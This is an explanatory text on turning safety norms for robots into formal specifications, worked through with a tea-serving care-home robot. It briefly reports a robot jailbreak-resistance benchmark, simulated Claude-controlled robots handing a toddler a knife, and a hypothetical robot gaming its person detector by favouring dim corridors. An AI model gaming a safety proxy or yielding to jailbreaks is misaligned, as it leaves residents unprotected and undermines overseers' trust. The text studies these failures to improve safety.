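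He also points to bridges, which engineers build safely using design rules, tables of material properties and knowledge of where their models apply. He wants to write these rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so a machine can confirm that a design follows them. Such a proof would start from rules and measurements that engineers already trust, without deriving them from particle physics. Engineers could treat the burn model the same way, stating its fitted constants as assumptions that a burn specialist can inspect.

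## Tying words such as "person" and "injury" to physical states

The burn model predicts what hot tea does to skin, but it needs the skin's location as an input. The tea robot's cameras produce grids of coloured dots, which its world model may turn into shapes with positions and speeds. Those numbers don't label one shape as a resident and another as a coat over a chair. A formula about people is therefore only as reliable as the procedure that identifies which parts of the model represent people. If that procedure misses a woman asleep under a blanket, the rule that hot tea never touches a person can hold in the model while the tea scalds her.

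### Three ways to ground a word

An engineer can write the definition by hand, which works when the word is close to something a sensor measures. "Too hot to serve" can mean above 50 °C, and "in the corridor" can mean inside a rectangle on the floor plan. Anyone can read such a definition and object to it, and a verifier can use it directly. "Person" is much harder to define this way. A definition such as "a warm object between 40 centimetres and two metres tall" could include a large dog, and it misses a resident lying on the floor.

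For a word like "person", engineers can train a classifier on labelled examples and use its output as a predicate in a formula, as at level 4 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of specifications. People can then read and debate every word of the rule except "person". The method is suitable if people mostly agree on the labels and someone can measure the error rate where the robot will work. The logic treats the classifier as a black box, so a verifier proves facts about whatever the classifier labels as a person.

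Other words, such as "dangerous", depend on the whole situation. A full kettle that is harmless on a kitchen counter is dangerous next to a toddler, so a classifier that recognizes kettles doesn't help much. A language or vision model can judge the scene as a whole, including rare combinations nobody listed. But its answer may change with the wording of the question, and its score on test questions doesn't establish its error rate in a particular building. Such a model is better at suggesting rules or adding a layer of caution than at supplying the predicate a proof depends on.

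### From a scene to a motion limit

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, combined these methods on a robot arm. A language model decides which arrangements of objects are unsafe, and hand-written geometry turns its answers into limits on movement:

1. Software merges 50 to 200 camera images with depth readings into a three-dimensional map, in which each object is a labelled cloud of points.
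2. For each object, the program asks GPT-4o whether it would be unsafe to hold, say, a cup of water above it, under it or around it. It asks several times and takes the majority answer. It also asks whether the arm should be cautious near the object and whether it may rotate the cup.
3. Each unsafe arrangement becomes a forbidden region. For a cup of water and a laptop, this is the shape of the laptop stretched upwards beyond the arm's reach.
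4. A filter changes the arm's commands as little as possible while keeping the gripper out of every region.

The filter uses a function h that is positive outside a region and 0 at its edge. It permits only movements that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α(h) is, for example, h². The closer the gripper gets, the more slowly it may approach. If it starts at h₀ and always approaches as fast as the rule allows, then h = h₀ / (1 + h₀t) after time t, which keeps shrinking but never reaches 0. To make the arm more cautious, Brunke and colleagues used h²/4, which cuts the permitted rate of approach to a quarter.

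In the experiments, people steered the arm by remote control through 40 runs with each type of filter. With a cup of water near some books, the arm broke a constraint 70% of the time without a filter and 65% of the time with a filter that only prevents collisions. With the full filter, it broke no constraints in any run.

That zero covers only the constraints in the system, and the language model wrote the ones about unsafe arrangements. In a separate test against more than 50 correct constraints, GPT-4o found 99% of them when asked about one arrangement at a time, and 60% of its proposals were correct. When asked for everything at once, it found 78%, and 29% of its proposals were correct. Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until they were satisfied with the accuracy on this set, so results in new rooms may be worse. Missing a constraint is more serious than adding a needless one,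 because it leaves the laptop unprotected rather than just making the arm take a detour.

The tea robot would need a guarantee that the cup stays upright. This system doesn't provide one, because its rule against tilting the cup is only a penalty that the filter weighs against following the command. The robot would also need to handle moving surroundings, since a resident's hand doesn't stay where the map shows it. The scenes were static except for what the arm itself moved, and Brunke and colleagues leave moving surroundings to future work.

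### Failures that a network learns from images

A forbidden region can represent "above the laptop", but a spill has no simple shape. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy's *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a classifier to detect failures inside a learned world model. The world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers z (544 numbers in one experiment) and predicts how each action changes z. The classifier gives each z a score ℓ(z), which is negative for a failure.

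Recognising a spill isn't enough, because the robot has to act before the spill becomes unavoidable. The filter therefore uses a second score, which in its simplest form is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)) },

where f(z, a) is the predicted next state after action a. V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ along the best path open to the robot. Suppose a cup has tipped too far to save but no tea has left it yet. ℓ might still be 0.3, but if every action leads to a spill with a score of −1, V is already −1. When a proposed action would make V negative, the filter replaces it with a safer one. Nobody can calculate V exactly for 544 numbers, so the filter has to learn an approximation.

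*AnySafe* (2025) lets a user choose the forbidden condition while the robot is running by supplying an image. The filter then avoids every state whose z is more similar to the image's z than a calibrated threshold allows. A carer could supply a photograph of tea pooling on a tray, but the network might judge similarity partly by the tray's colour, which the carer didn't intend.

In these filters, the predicate, the predicted movements and V all come from training. The filters therefore rely on the world model's predictions, which may be wrong in situations unlike the training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses this weakness.

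### Test questions from hospital records

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models can recognise when an injury is about to happen. They draw on a US database that collects reports of some 500,000 injuries a year from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals. Sermanet and colleagues used language models to turn these reports into situations paired with actions that make an injury more or less likely. To produce harder questions, they had a model extend a situation with a statement that would reverse the correct answer.

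In one case from the second version, by Jindal and colleagues, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to pick the most likely injury and its severity, then judge how alerting the grandmother would change the risk. Five human raters per case supply the correct answers. The second version has 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos made by a video generator.

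The leading models of September 2025 were good at naming the likely injury in a written scenario, but weaker at judging the effects of actions. The top scores were 74% for predicting whether an action would raise or lower the risk and 66% for predicting how severe the injury would be after the action. Accuracy in recognising risks fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5 when the scenario was a video instead of text. When asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos.

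Jindal and colleagues removed cases on which the raters disagreed too much. This was reasonable because a test needs correct answers, but it also removed many of the borderline cases that make "harm" a vague term, so a high score shows that a model can recognise clear injuries.

Newer models do much better. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. According to Google DeepMind's charts, as listed in *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), the model scored 93.0% on a test of whether a person is within about a metre, compared with 51.1% for its predecessor from April 2026. It scored 97.9% on following safety instructions, up from 47.2%. But according to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), users should not rely on the model for safety-critical work,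 such as healthcare.

Two recent benchmarks test related abilities. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says that ASIMOV-Agentic measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a human for help when it is unsure. Asking for help would be useful if the tea robot couldn't tell whether a bundle of blankets contained a resident. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released in November 2026, covers deliberate attempts to persuade a robot to break its rules. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a resistance rate of 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon.

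A model that is harmless in text can still cause harm when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always harmless in text, but with the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in real homes. The models' good behaviour in text suggests that they had the right norm but failed to connect it to what was in front of the robot.

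### When the model contains no "person"

A world model learned from raw data divides the world in whatever way helps it predict, and its divisions may not match human words. Finding the human concept in such a model is called the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of things a model represents. The usual example is a machine built to make diamonds, with "diamond" defined as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. If the machine later adopts a theory of physics in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal no longer refers to anything in its model.

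Peter de Blanc described this situation in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He proposed finding a probabilistic mapping between the states of the old and new models that makes the two behave as similarly as possible, then using it to translate the goal into the new model. Suppose the tea robot's old model contains "person in chair 4", and an update replaces that model with one of heat and light in thousands of small cells. The mapping would match "person in chair 4" to patterns of cells that change as the person did in the old model. If the new model represents a sleeping resident and an electric blanket in the same way, no mapping can separate them.

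John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) adds that people care about variables in their own models of the world. For example, a daughter wants her mother to be comfortable in the care home, even when nobody is watching. To build a robot that respects this wish, an engineer needs a pointer from the daughter's idea of comfort to something in the robot's model, but that model may contain nothing suitable. Some things people care about, such as ghosts, may not correspond to anything in the world either.

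### What the natural latents theorems prove

The problem would be easier if very different minds tended to form the same concepts, an idea known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) cite some encouraging evidence that babies learn new words from a handful of examples and that neural networks seem to contain representations of many human concepts. They then prove conditions under which one agent can be sure that its concept can be translated into another agent's model.

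Call the agents Alice and Bob. They make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents, which are variables that neither agent observes directly. Two conditions matter for a latent Λ:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. Λ accounts for everything the two observations have in common.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

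A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. We can determine it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, measuring the molecules in one portion gives us almost no information about those in a distant one.

By the first theorem, a latent that satisfies mediation determines every latent that satisfies redundancy. Any fact that can be recovered from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone is information they share, and a mediating latent contains all the information they share. The second theorem applies when both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's must be recoverable from each.

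Both theorems also hold approximately. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, and Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000. The second batch almost reveals whether heads or tails had the majority in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The first theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits.

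In the care home, let X₁ and X₂ be the views of a chair from two cameras. If each view alone shows whether somebody is sitting there, any model that fully explains what the views have in common must contain that information. But a model could omit a scald that only one camera can see and still explain everything the views share.

The theorems guarantee that a translation exists, but not that it is short or that anyone can find it. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Natural latents also don't always exist. "Somebody is in the chair" isn't one for the two cameras, because both views also show her posture and her cardigan, and a natural latent would have to include all such shared details. "Injury" is less promising than "person", since on a comparative definition it depends on what would have happened otherwise, which no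 camera records.

### What a missed person does to a proof

Suppose the tea robot's person detector misses 1 case in 1,000, and a verifier has proved that the controller never lets hot tea touch anyone the detector reports. If the robot meets one person per delivery, the probability of a delivery without a scald is at least

1 − 0.001 = 0.999.

The care home requires a probability above 0.9995, so the robot fails the requirement even though the proof about the controller is correct. Most misses would probably end without a scald, but the proof doesn't cover what happens after a miss. If misses are independent, the chance of n deliveries without one is 0.999ⁿ, which is 97% for 30 deliveries and 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same formula, (1 − ε)ⁿ, to a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step.

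One remedy is to add a heat sensor that also misses 1 person in 1,000, and to stop the robot if either device reports someone. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the failure rates of two redundant components multiply if the failures are independent, which here gives one joint miss in a million. But a thick blanket hides both a resident's outline and her warmth. The guarantee therefore depends on how often the heat sensor misses a person whom the camera has already missed:

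| Share of the camera's misses that the heat sensor also misses | Joint misses per million cases | Guaranteed probability of no scald | Above 0.9995? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 | 0.999999 | Yes |
| 1% | 10 | 0.99999 | Yes |
| 10% | 100 | 0.9999 | Yes |
| 50% | 500 | 0.9995 | No |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.999 | No |

If the sensors share a tenth of their misses, the guaranteed risk is 100 times as high as the figure calculated by assuming their misses are independent. About 3,000 test cases without a miss are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that one sensor misses no more than 1 in 1,000, but it takes about three million cases to show that joint misses are no more common than one in a million.

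Misses can also cluster on one person. If the robot serves 50 residents equally often and the detector misses only one of them, a woman who sits under a dark blanket, it misses her 1 time in 20 even though the average miss rate is still 1 in 1,000.

The error rate can also change once a planner starts to optimise. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may match human judgement in normal situations but stop matching it when a system uses it as a target. A robot that learns to deliver quickly but has to slow down whenever the detector reports a person may come to prefer a dim corridor where the detector reports fewer people. An error rate measured in the bright dining room wouldn't apply there.

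### Specifying the whole system instead

Nobody can write down which grids of pixels show a person, so a person detector has no complete specification to meet. Dalrymple and colleagues cite a reply by Seshia and colleagues, who argue that engineers can often specify safety for the whole system even if they can't do so for each part. If a world model contains the positions of a car and the people around it, engineers can easily state that the car must not hit anyone. The verifier then checks the complete car, including its detector's mistakes, against that requirement.

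Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia applied this approach to an automatic braking system. They compared a version whose detector is always right with one whose detector is always wrong. In situations where both versions gave the same result, the detector made no difference, so they could focus their search for errors on the remaining situations.

When the tea robot's detector misses a person, the miss can cause harm only if that person is within reach of a full cup. Suppose that, according to the world model, only 1 miss in 20 happens at close range and the robot's speed limit makes all the others harmless. The guaranteed probability then rises from 0.999 to 1 − 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.99995, and the robot passes with the same detector. But the engineer has to measure the 1 in 20, because detectors may do worse at close range, where a body fills the whole image.

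A specification for the whole system still needs grounding. In a simulation, the programmer decides which shapes count as people, so the result covers residents under blankets only if the programmer included some. An engineer can sometimes choose a rule whose words are easier to tie to physical states. "The robot never carries liquid above 50 °C" requires only a reliable thermometer, and in the experiments with hot water, injury at that temperature took about five minutes. The rule protects residents whether or not the detector finds them, but it also means the robot can serve only lukewarm tea.

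## Writing the norm as a formula

Even a rule about a thermometer reading contains the word "never", and a verifier needs to know exactly what that means. Temporal logic builds exact statements about time from predicates and a few operators. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs describe the two most useful versions for robots in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026). Linear temporal logic describes sequences of separate steps. Signal temporal logic describes measurements that change continuously, such as temperature, and allows time limits. Both use these operators:

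- G p ("always p"): p holds at every moment.
- F p ("eventually p"): p holds at some moment.
- p U q ("p until q"): q holds at some moment, and p holds at every moment before it.

### "Never spill scalding tea on anyone"

Let T be the temperature of any spilled tea in °C, and d its distance in centimetres from the nearest skin. As long as the robot has spilled nothing, d counts as 100. In signal temporal logic, the norm for a ten-minute delivery could be

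G[0,600] ( T ≤ 50 or d ≥ 2 ).

This formula means "at every moment of the next 600 seconds, any spilled tea is no hotter than 50 °C or is at least 2 centimetres from anyone's skin." The burn model suggests the 50 °C limit, and the 2-centimetre margin allows for sensor errors.

An engineer wants to know both whether a trajectory satisfies this formula and by how much. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas) and *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler) developed a measure of this called robustness. The robustness of each predicate is its margin, here 50 − T and d − 2. "Or" takes the larger of two values, "and" takes the smaller, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

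Suppose tea runs across a cold metal table towards a resident's hand:

| Seconds | T (°C) | d (cm) | 50 − T | d − 2 | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 40 | −20 | 38 | 38 |
| 5 | 68 | 15 | −18 | 13 | 13 |
| 10 | 64 | 6 | −14 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 57 | 3 | −7 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 49 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The formula also covers the moments between the readings. If temperature and distance change steadily between the last two rows, the tea is at 51.2 °C and 0.8 centimetres from her hand at 18.6 seconds. The robustness is then about −1.2, so the robot has broken the rule, even though the smallest value in the last column is positive, at 1. The robot has not scalded her, because the tea has cooled to 49 °C by the time it touches her.

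Without the safety margin, the second predicate would be d > 0, and boiling tea on bare skin would have a robustness of exactly 0. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) points out that the sign of the robustness can't show whether the formula holds in such a case, so one has to evaluate the true-or-false formula itself.

Robustness doesn't measure how badly someone is hurt. Tea that touches skin at 60 °C and tea that touches it at 95 °C both get −2, because "or" takes the larger value. A splash gets the same value as a long soaking, although how bad the burn is depends heavily on time. The calculation also treats one degree as equal to one centimetre, so measuring distance in millimetres would change the result. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that combines the size of a violation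 with its duration.

A robot that never leaves the kitchen scores 98, so the specification also has to require the robot to serve tea. The formula G( ordered ⇒ F[0,900] served ) requires it to serve tea within 15 minutes of every order. To make the robot wait for the tea to cool, an engineer could add (not served) U (tea ≤ 50 °C). This formula also requires the tea to cool eventually, because U ("until") is false if its second condition is never met.

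The order of the operators matters too. Tumova and colleagues give an example of a robot that should avoid an epoxy floor, and write the requirement as "not G epoxy". The robot would satisfy that formula by being off the floor for a single moment. The correct formula is G(not epoxy).

### Probabilities, baselines and pairs of trajectories

Let φ stand for the formula about spilled tea. To allow for a small risk of a spill, an engineer can use a probabilistic temporal logic and write

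P≥0.9995( φ ),

which means that a delivery satisfies φ with a probability of at least 0.9995. Someone still has to justify that number.

The bound relative to doing nothing, from the thesis by Ammann, involves two probabilities. If "relative to" means a difference, the tea robot's specification could be

P_robot( F[0,600] scald ) − P_idle( F[0,600] scald ) ≤ 0.0001.

*Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) provides a logic with an operator for such differences. It treats a switch from one policy to another as an intervention in a causal model. Suppose again that the robot scalds someone in 2 of 10,000 deliveries and a carer does so in 3. If a carer serves the tea whenever the robot is idle, the difference is −0.0001 and the robot passes. If nobody serves it, the difference is 0.0002 and the robot fails.

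The difference compares averages, so it doesn't show whether the robot scalds people whom the carer would have spared. The logic can also express, for a single past delivery, the probability that the resident would have escaped the scald if the robot had stopped ten seconds earlier. But this probability isn't unique, because different hidden random influences can explain the same observed step. Kazemi and Paoletti therefore assume that the outcome stays the same unless the intervention makes some other outcome relatively more likely. They tested the logic only in small grid worlds. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) combines temporal and counterfactual operators for infinite sequences, without needing probabilities.

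Some norms compare several trajectories. "Be equally careful with everyone" might become

for all trajectories τ and τ′: if τ and τ′ differ only in the resident's skin colour, then | c(τ) − c(τ′) | ≤ 1,

where c is the closest distance, in centimetres, between the cup and the resident. Computer scientists call such a statement a hyperproperty. Nobody could detect a violation by watching one delivery, since each delivery might look careful enough on its own.

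### What rewards can't express

An ordinary reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the agent maximises the expected total, usually discounting later rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that such functions can't express three kinds of task.

The first combines several objectives. Suppose a care home wants as many cups of tea as possible, but no more than five spills a year, and can choose between three policies:

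| Policy | Spills a year | Cups an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 5 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Fast | 10 | 20 |

Medium is the best policy within the limit. Instead of setting a limit, we could score each policy as cups − w × spills, where w is the penalty for each spill. Medium then beats Slow only if w is below 1, and beats Fast only if w is above 2, so no value of w makes Medium the best. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if the ranking is equivalent to a weighted sum like this one. Apart from degenerate cases, that excludes limits, strict priorities and "make the worst result as good as possible".

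The second kind is risk aversion, such as preferring a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Researchers usually model this by applying a curve to the total. But if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice, no reward function can reproduce the curved total for every trajectory.

The third kind concerns what an agent could do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start". In any known environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and write a reward that works there, but no single reward works in every environment. Relative reachability, the penalty for making states harder to reach, avoids this limit because it depends on how the environment works.

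These theorems use a strict definition of "express", which requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy the best, a suitable reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter definition because training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. They also note that specialised learning algorithms can handle many of these tasks.

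Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so robustness would be a poor target. An agent that maximised the robustness of a rule about its distance from residents would score higher with every extra centimetre and might end up avoiding them altogether. An upper limit on the score isn't always enough. A probability can't exceed 1, but a robot told to maximise the probability of φ may never reach 1, so it would always have a reason to slow down further. If it only has to satisfy P≥0.9995( φ ), that reason disappears once the probability reaches 0.9995.

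### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes every available trajectory breaks a rule. If a child runs in front of the tea robot, stopping hard may spill tea on a resident, while braking gently may let the robot bump into the child. The conjunction of both rules is false either way, so the robot can't use it to choose between the two.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the rulebooks they developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a trajectory violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might multiply the time the car spends above the limit by the largest excess. For harm, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone at least slows down.

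The rulebook then ranks the rules. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If all the rules are in one strict order, this works like alphabetical order, and the highest-ranked rule on which two trajectories differ determines which is better.

In one experiment, a car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and approach at 1 metre per second. The car can slow down by at most 3.5 metres per second every second, so it can't avoid a collision. It can stay in its lane and hit a vehicle driving on the wrong side, or swerve and hit one on the correct side. If the car stays in its lane and brakes at once, it is travelling at about 4.1 metres per second when it hits the vehicle. If swerving gave it one more metre to brake,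 that speed would fall to about 3.4.

| Rule, highest first | Stay in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a collision that is the car's fault | 0 | 3.4 |
| Speed of a collision that someone else causes | 4.1 | 0 |

With this rulebook, the car stays in its lane because the first rule takes priority. If a single rule covered all collisions, the car would swerve, because 3.4 is better than 4.1. The planner made the same choices in the experiment. Ranking fault first therefore led to a faster collision, which would be hard to defend if the only norm were "don't cause harm".

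Another problem with a strict ranking is that no improvement on a lower rule can make up for even the slightest loss on a higher one. If the tea robot ranked scalds above collisions, it would knock over three people to keep one hot drop off a resident's sleeve. Halder and colleagues convert the ranking into a single number by rounding each violation to one of a limited number of steps and giving higher rules the more significant digits. They can then use standard planning software, and differences too small to survive the rounding no longer affect the choice of plan.

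The ranking can also be incomplete. In an example with a parked vehicle, Censi and colleagues leave open whether keeping clear of the vehicle matters more than staying in the lane. Some trajectories are then incomparable, so the manufacturer can choose between them. Adding a priority between the two rules makes these trajectories comparable and never reverses a preference the rulebook already had. A new rule is guaranteed to preserve existing preferences only if it is added at the bottom of the ranking.

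The company's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". They argue that the priorities for safety and liability should be set in national or global regulations after public debate, not by engineers.

Dalrymple and colleagues use a rulebook as the specification in their self-driving car example. But a rulebook only ranks trajectories, and the least bad one may still be terrible. A verifier also needs limits, such as a maximum probability of violating the top rule.

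### When, then, unless

Many exceptions are foreseeable, and people who aren't engineers often know them best. Lawyers, ethicists and carers can write norms as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules, a fixed format that software can translate into logic. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) gives this rule for an assistive robot called ALMI: "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater".

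The difficult word is "unless". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a care robot that should open the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is also highly distressed. Some formalisations treat "unless" as "or", with both sides allowed to be true. "The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" would then permit it to open them in front of an undressed user. The paper therefore recommends "if, then, else". *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a similar structure to make the rules executable. For the tea robot, it could look like this:

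- If a resident orders tea and her hands are steady, hand her the cup.
- If she orders tea, her hands shake and there is a table within reach, put the cup on the table.
- If she orders tea, her hands shake and there is no table within reach, call a carer.

The executable rules can also include an "otherwise" clause for missed deadlines, such as apologising if the tea isn't ready in ten minutes.

Rules from several authors can conflict, and software can check them for five kinds of defect. The basic rule in the table is "when tea is ordered, serve it within 10 minutes".

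| Defect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering the rule always leads to a violation | Another rule forbids serving any tea for 15 minutes after an order |
| Situational conflict | The rules clash only in some situations | Another rule forbids disturbing a sleeping resident, and she falls asleep after ordering |
| Redundancy | Other rules already imply the rule | "When tea is ordered, serve it within 20 minutes" |
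| Insufficiency | The rules allow something they should prevent | No rule mentions the temperature |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules prevent something the robot is for | Another rule forbids entering any room with a person in it |

To test whether a rule is redundant, a program looks for behaviour that breaks that rule but follows all the others. If there is none, the rule is redundant. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends fixing vacuous conflicts first and redundancies last, because redundancies are the least severe and removing a conflict can change them.

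One checker, SLEECVAL, translates the rules into a language for timed processes and is best at finding clashes between pairs of rules. Another, *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), translates them into first-order logic, examines the whole set and highlights the cause of each defect. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) tested LEGOS-SLEEC on rules that technical and non-technical people wrote together for nine real-world case studies, and it found relevant defects. When it finds none, it produces a proof that the rules are free of these defects.

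*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) reports that people without technical training struggle to interpret SLEECVAL's counterexamples, and uses a language model to help them. One of its example rules requires a robot to call emergency support within two minutes of detecting a fall, "unless emergencyLevel>L4 then CallEmergencySupport". The exception has no deadline, so a carer could easily wonder whether the robot must call at once or may call at any time.

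### Harm through inaction

None of the formulas about spilled tea would make the robot help a resident who is about to trip. Asimov's First Law also forbids a robot to let someone come to harm by doing nothing. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a small robot that follows a version of this rule. A second robot, standing in for a person, could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, in its path.

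Every half second, the first robot simulated about 30 possible actions, each for ten seconds ahead, and estimated the danger to itself and to the "person". The paper illustrates the scoring with four actions, where 0 is safe, 4 is a slow collision and 10 is a fall into the hole:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
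| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If every action is equally safe for the person, the robot picks one that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and risks a collision, because that is the only way to prevent the fall. In the experiments with one "person", the robot intercepted it and turned it away from the hole every time.

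Winfield and colleagues then added a second "person" heading for the hole at the same distance. Winfield's blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) reports that in 33 runs, the robot saved one of the two in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14 (42%). There was enough time to save one, but the robot sometimes started towards one "person", turned towards the other and reached neither in time. The researchers had deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule, partly because they thought ethicists should decide on one.

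The dithering shows what a rule can miss if the robot applies it afresh every half second. A temporal formula can require commitment:

G( start(p) ⇒ ( pursue(p) U ( safe(p) or lost(p) ) ) ).

Once the robot starts towards person p, it keeps going until p is safe or beyond help. A reader's comment on the blog post quotes a similar solution from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot facing two equal evils picks one at random and sticks to its choice.

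Even with commitment, a usable formula has to limit the duty to help. Winfield's rule puts any reduction in danger to the person ahead of the robot's own task, which is manageable with one hole and two robots. In a care home, somebody is nearly always at some risk of falling, so a robot following this rule might never deliver any tea. The formula could limit the duty to falls the robot predicts within three metres while it isn't holding a hot drink.

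### From everyday wording to a formula

*Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) tries to keep a sentence's ambiguities visible when software translates it into a formula. The table lists common wordings of a norm, each with one possible formal version and the choice someone has to make.

| Wording | Formal construct | Choice it forces |
|---|---|---|
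| "Never scald anyone" | G[0,t] (not scald) | How long the rule applies, and what counts as a scald |
| "Avoid scalding anyone" | P≤ε( F[0,t] scald ) | How much risk to accept |
| "Serve tea promptly" | G( ordered ⇒ F[0,t] served ) | The deadline |
| "Wait until it has cooled" | (not served) U cool | What to do if it never cools |
| "Hand over the cup unless her hands shake" | If, then, else | What to do in the exceptional case, and how to detect it |
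| "Keep clear of people as far as possible" | A rulebook | Which rules rank higher, and how to measure a violation |
| "Don't make anyone less safe" | A limit on the difference between two probabilities | The baseline |
| "Don't let anyone fall" | G( danger ⇒ F[0,t] safe ) | Whom to help, and at what cost to others |
| "Be equally careful with everyone" | A hyperproperty | Which differences between people to ignore |

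## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The 0.9995 threshold in the formula P≥0.9995(φ) cannot be derived from the burn model or the person detector. Setting it to 1 would rule out every robot that serves hot tea, including one that spills far less than the carers do.

The number also means little without a unit. At 50 deliveries a day, the robot makes 18,250 a year, and a risk of 0.0005 per delivery adds up to about nine scalds. If it serves 50 residents equally often, each has about a one in six chance of a scald within a year. A manager who accepted "99.95% safe" per delivery might well object to the same risk stated per resident per year.

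### Limits by severity

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how likely a failure may be per flight hour, and the limits are stricter for worse outcomes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for aircraft manufacturers, sorts failures that affect safety into four classes. The last column adds a rough equivalent for the tea robot.

| Class | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Highest average probability per flight hour | In the care home |
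|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | Warm tea on a sleeve |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | A blistered hand |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | A scald that kills a frail resident |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths | About 1 in a billion | A battery fire at night |

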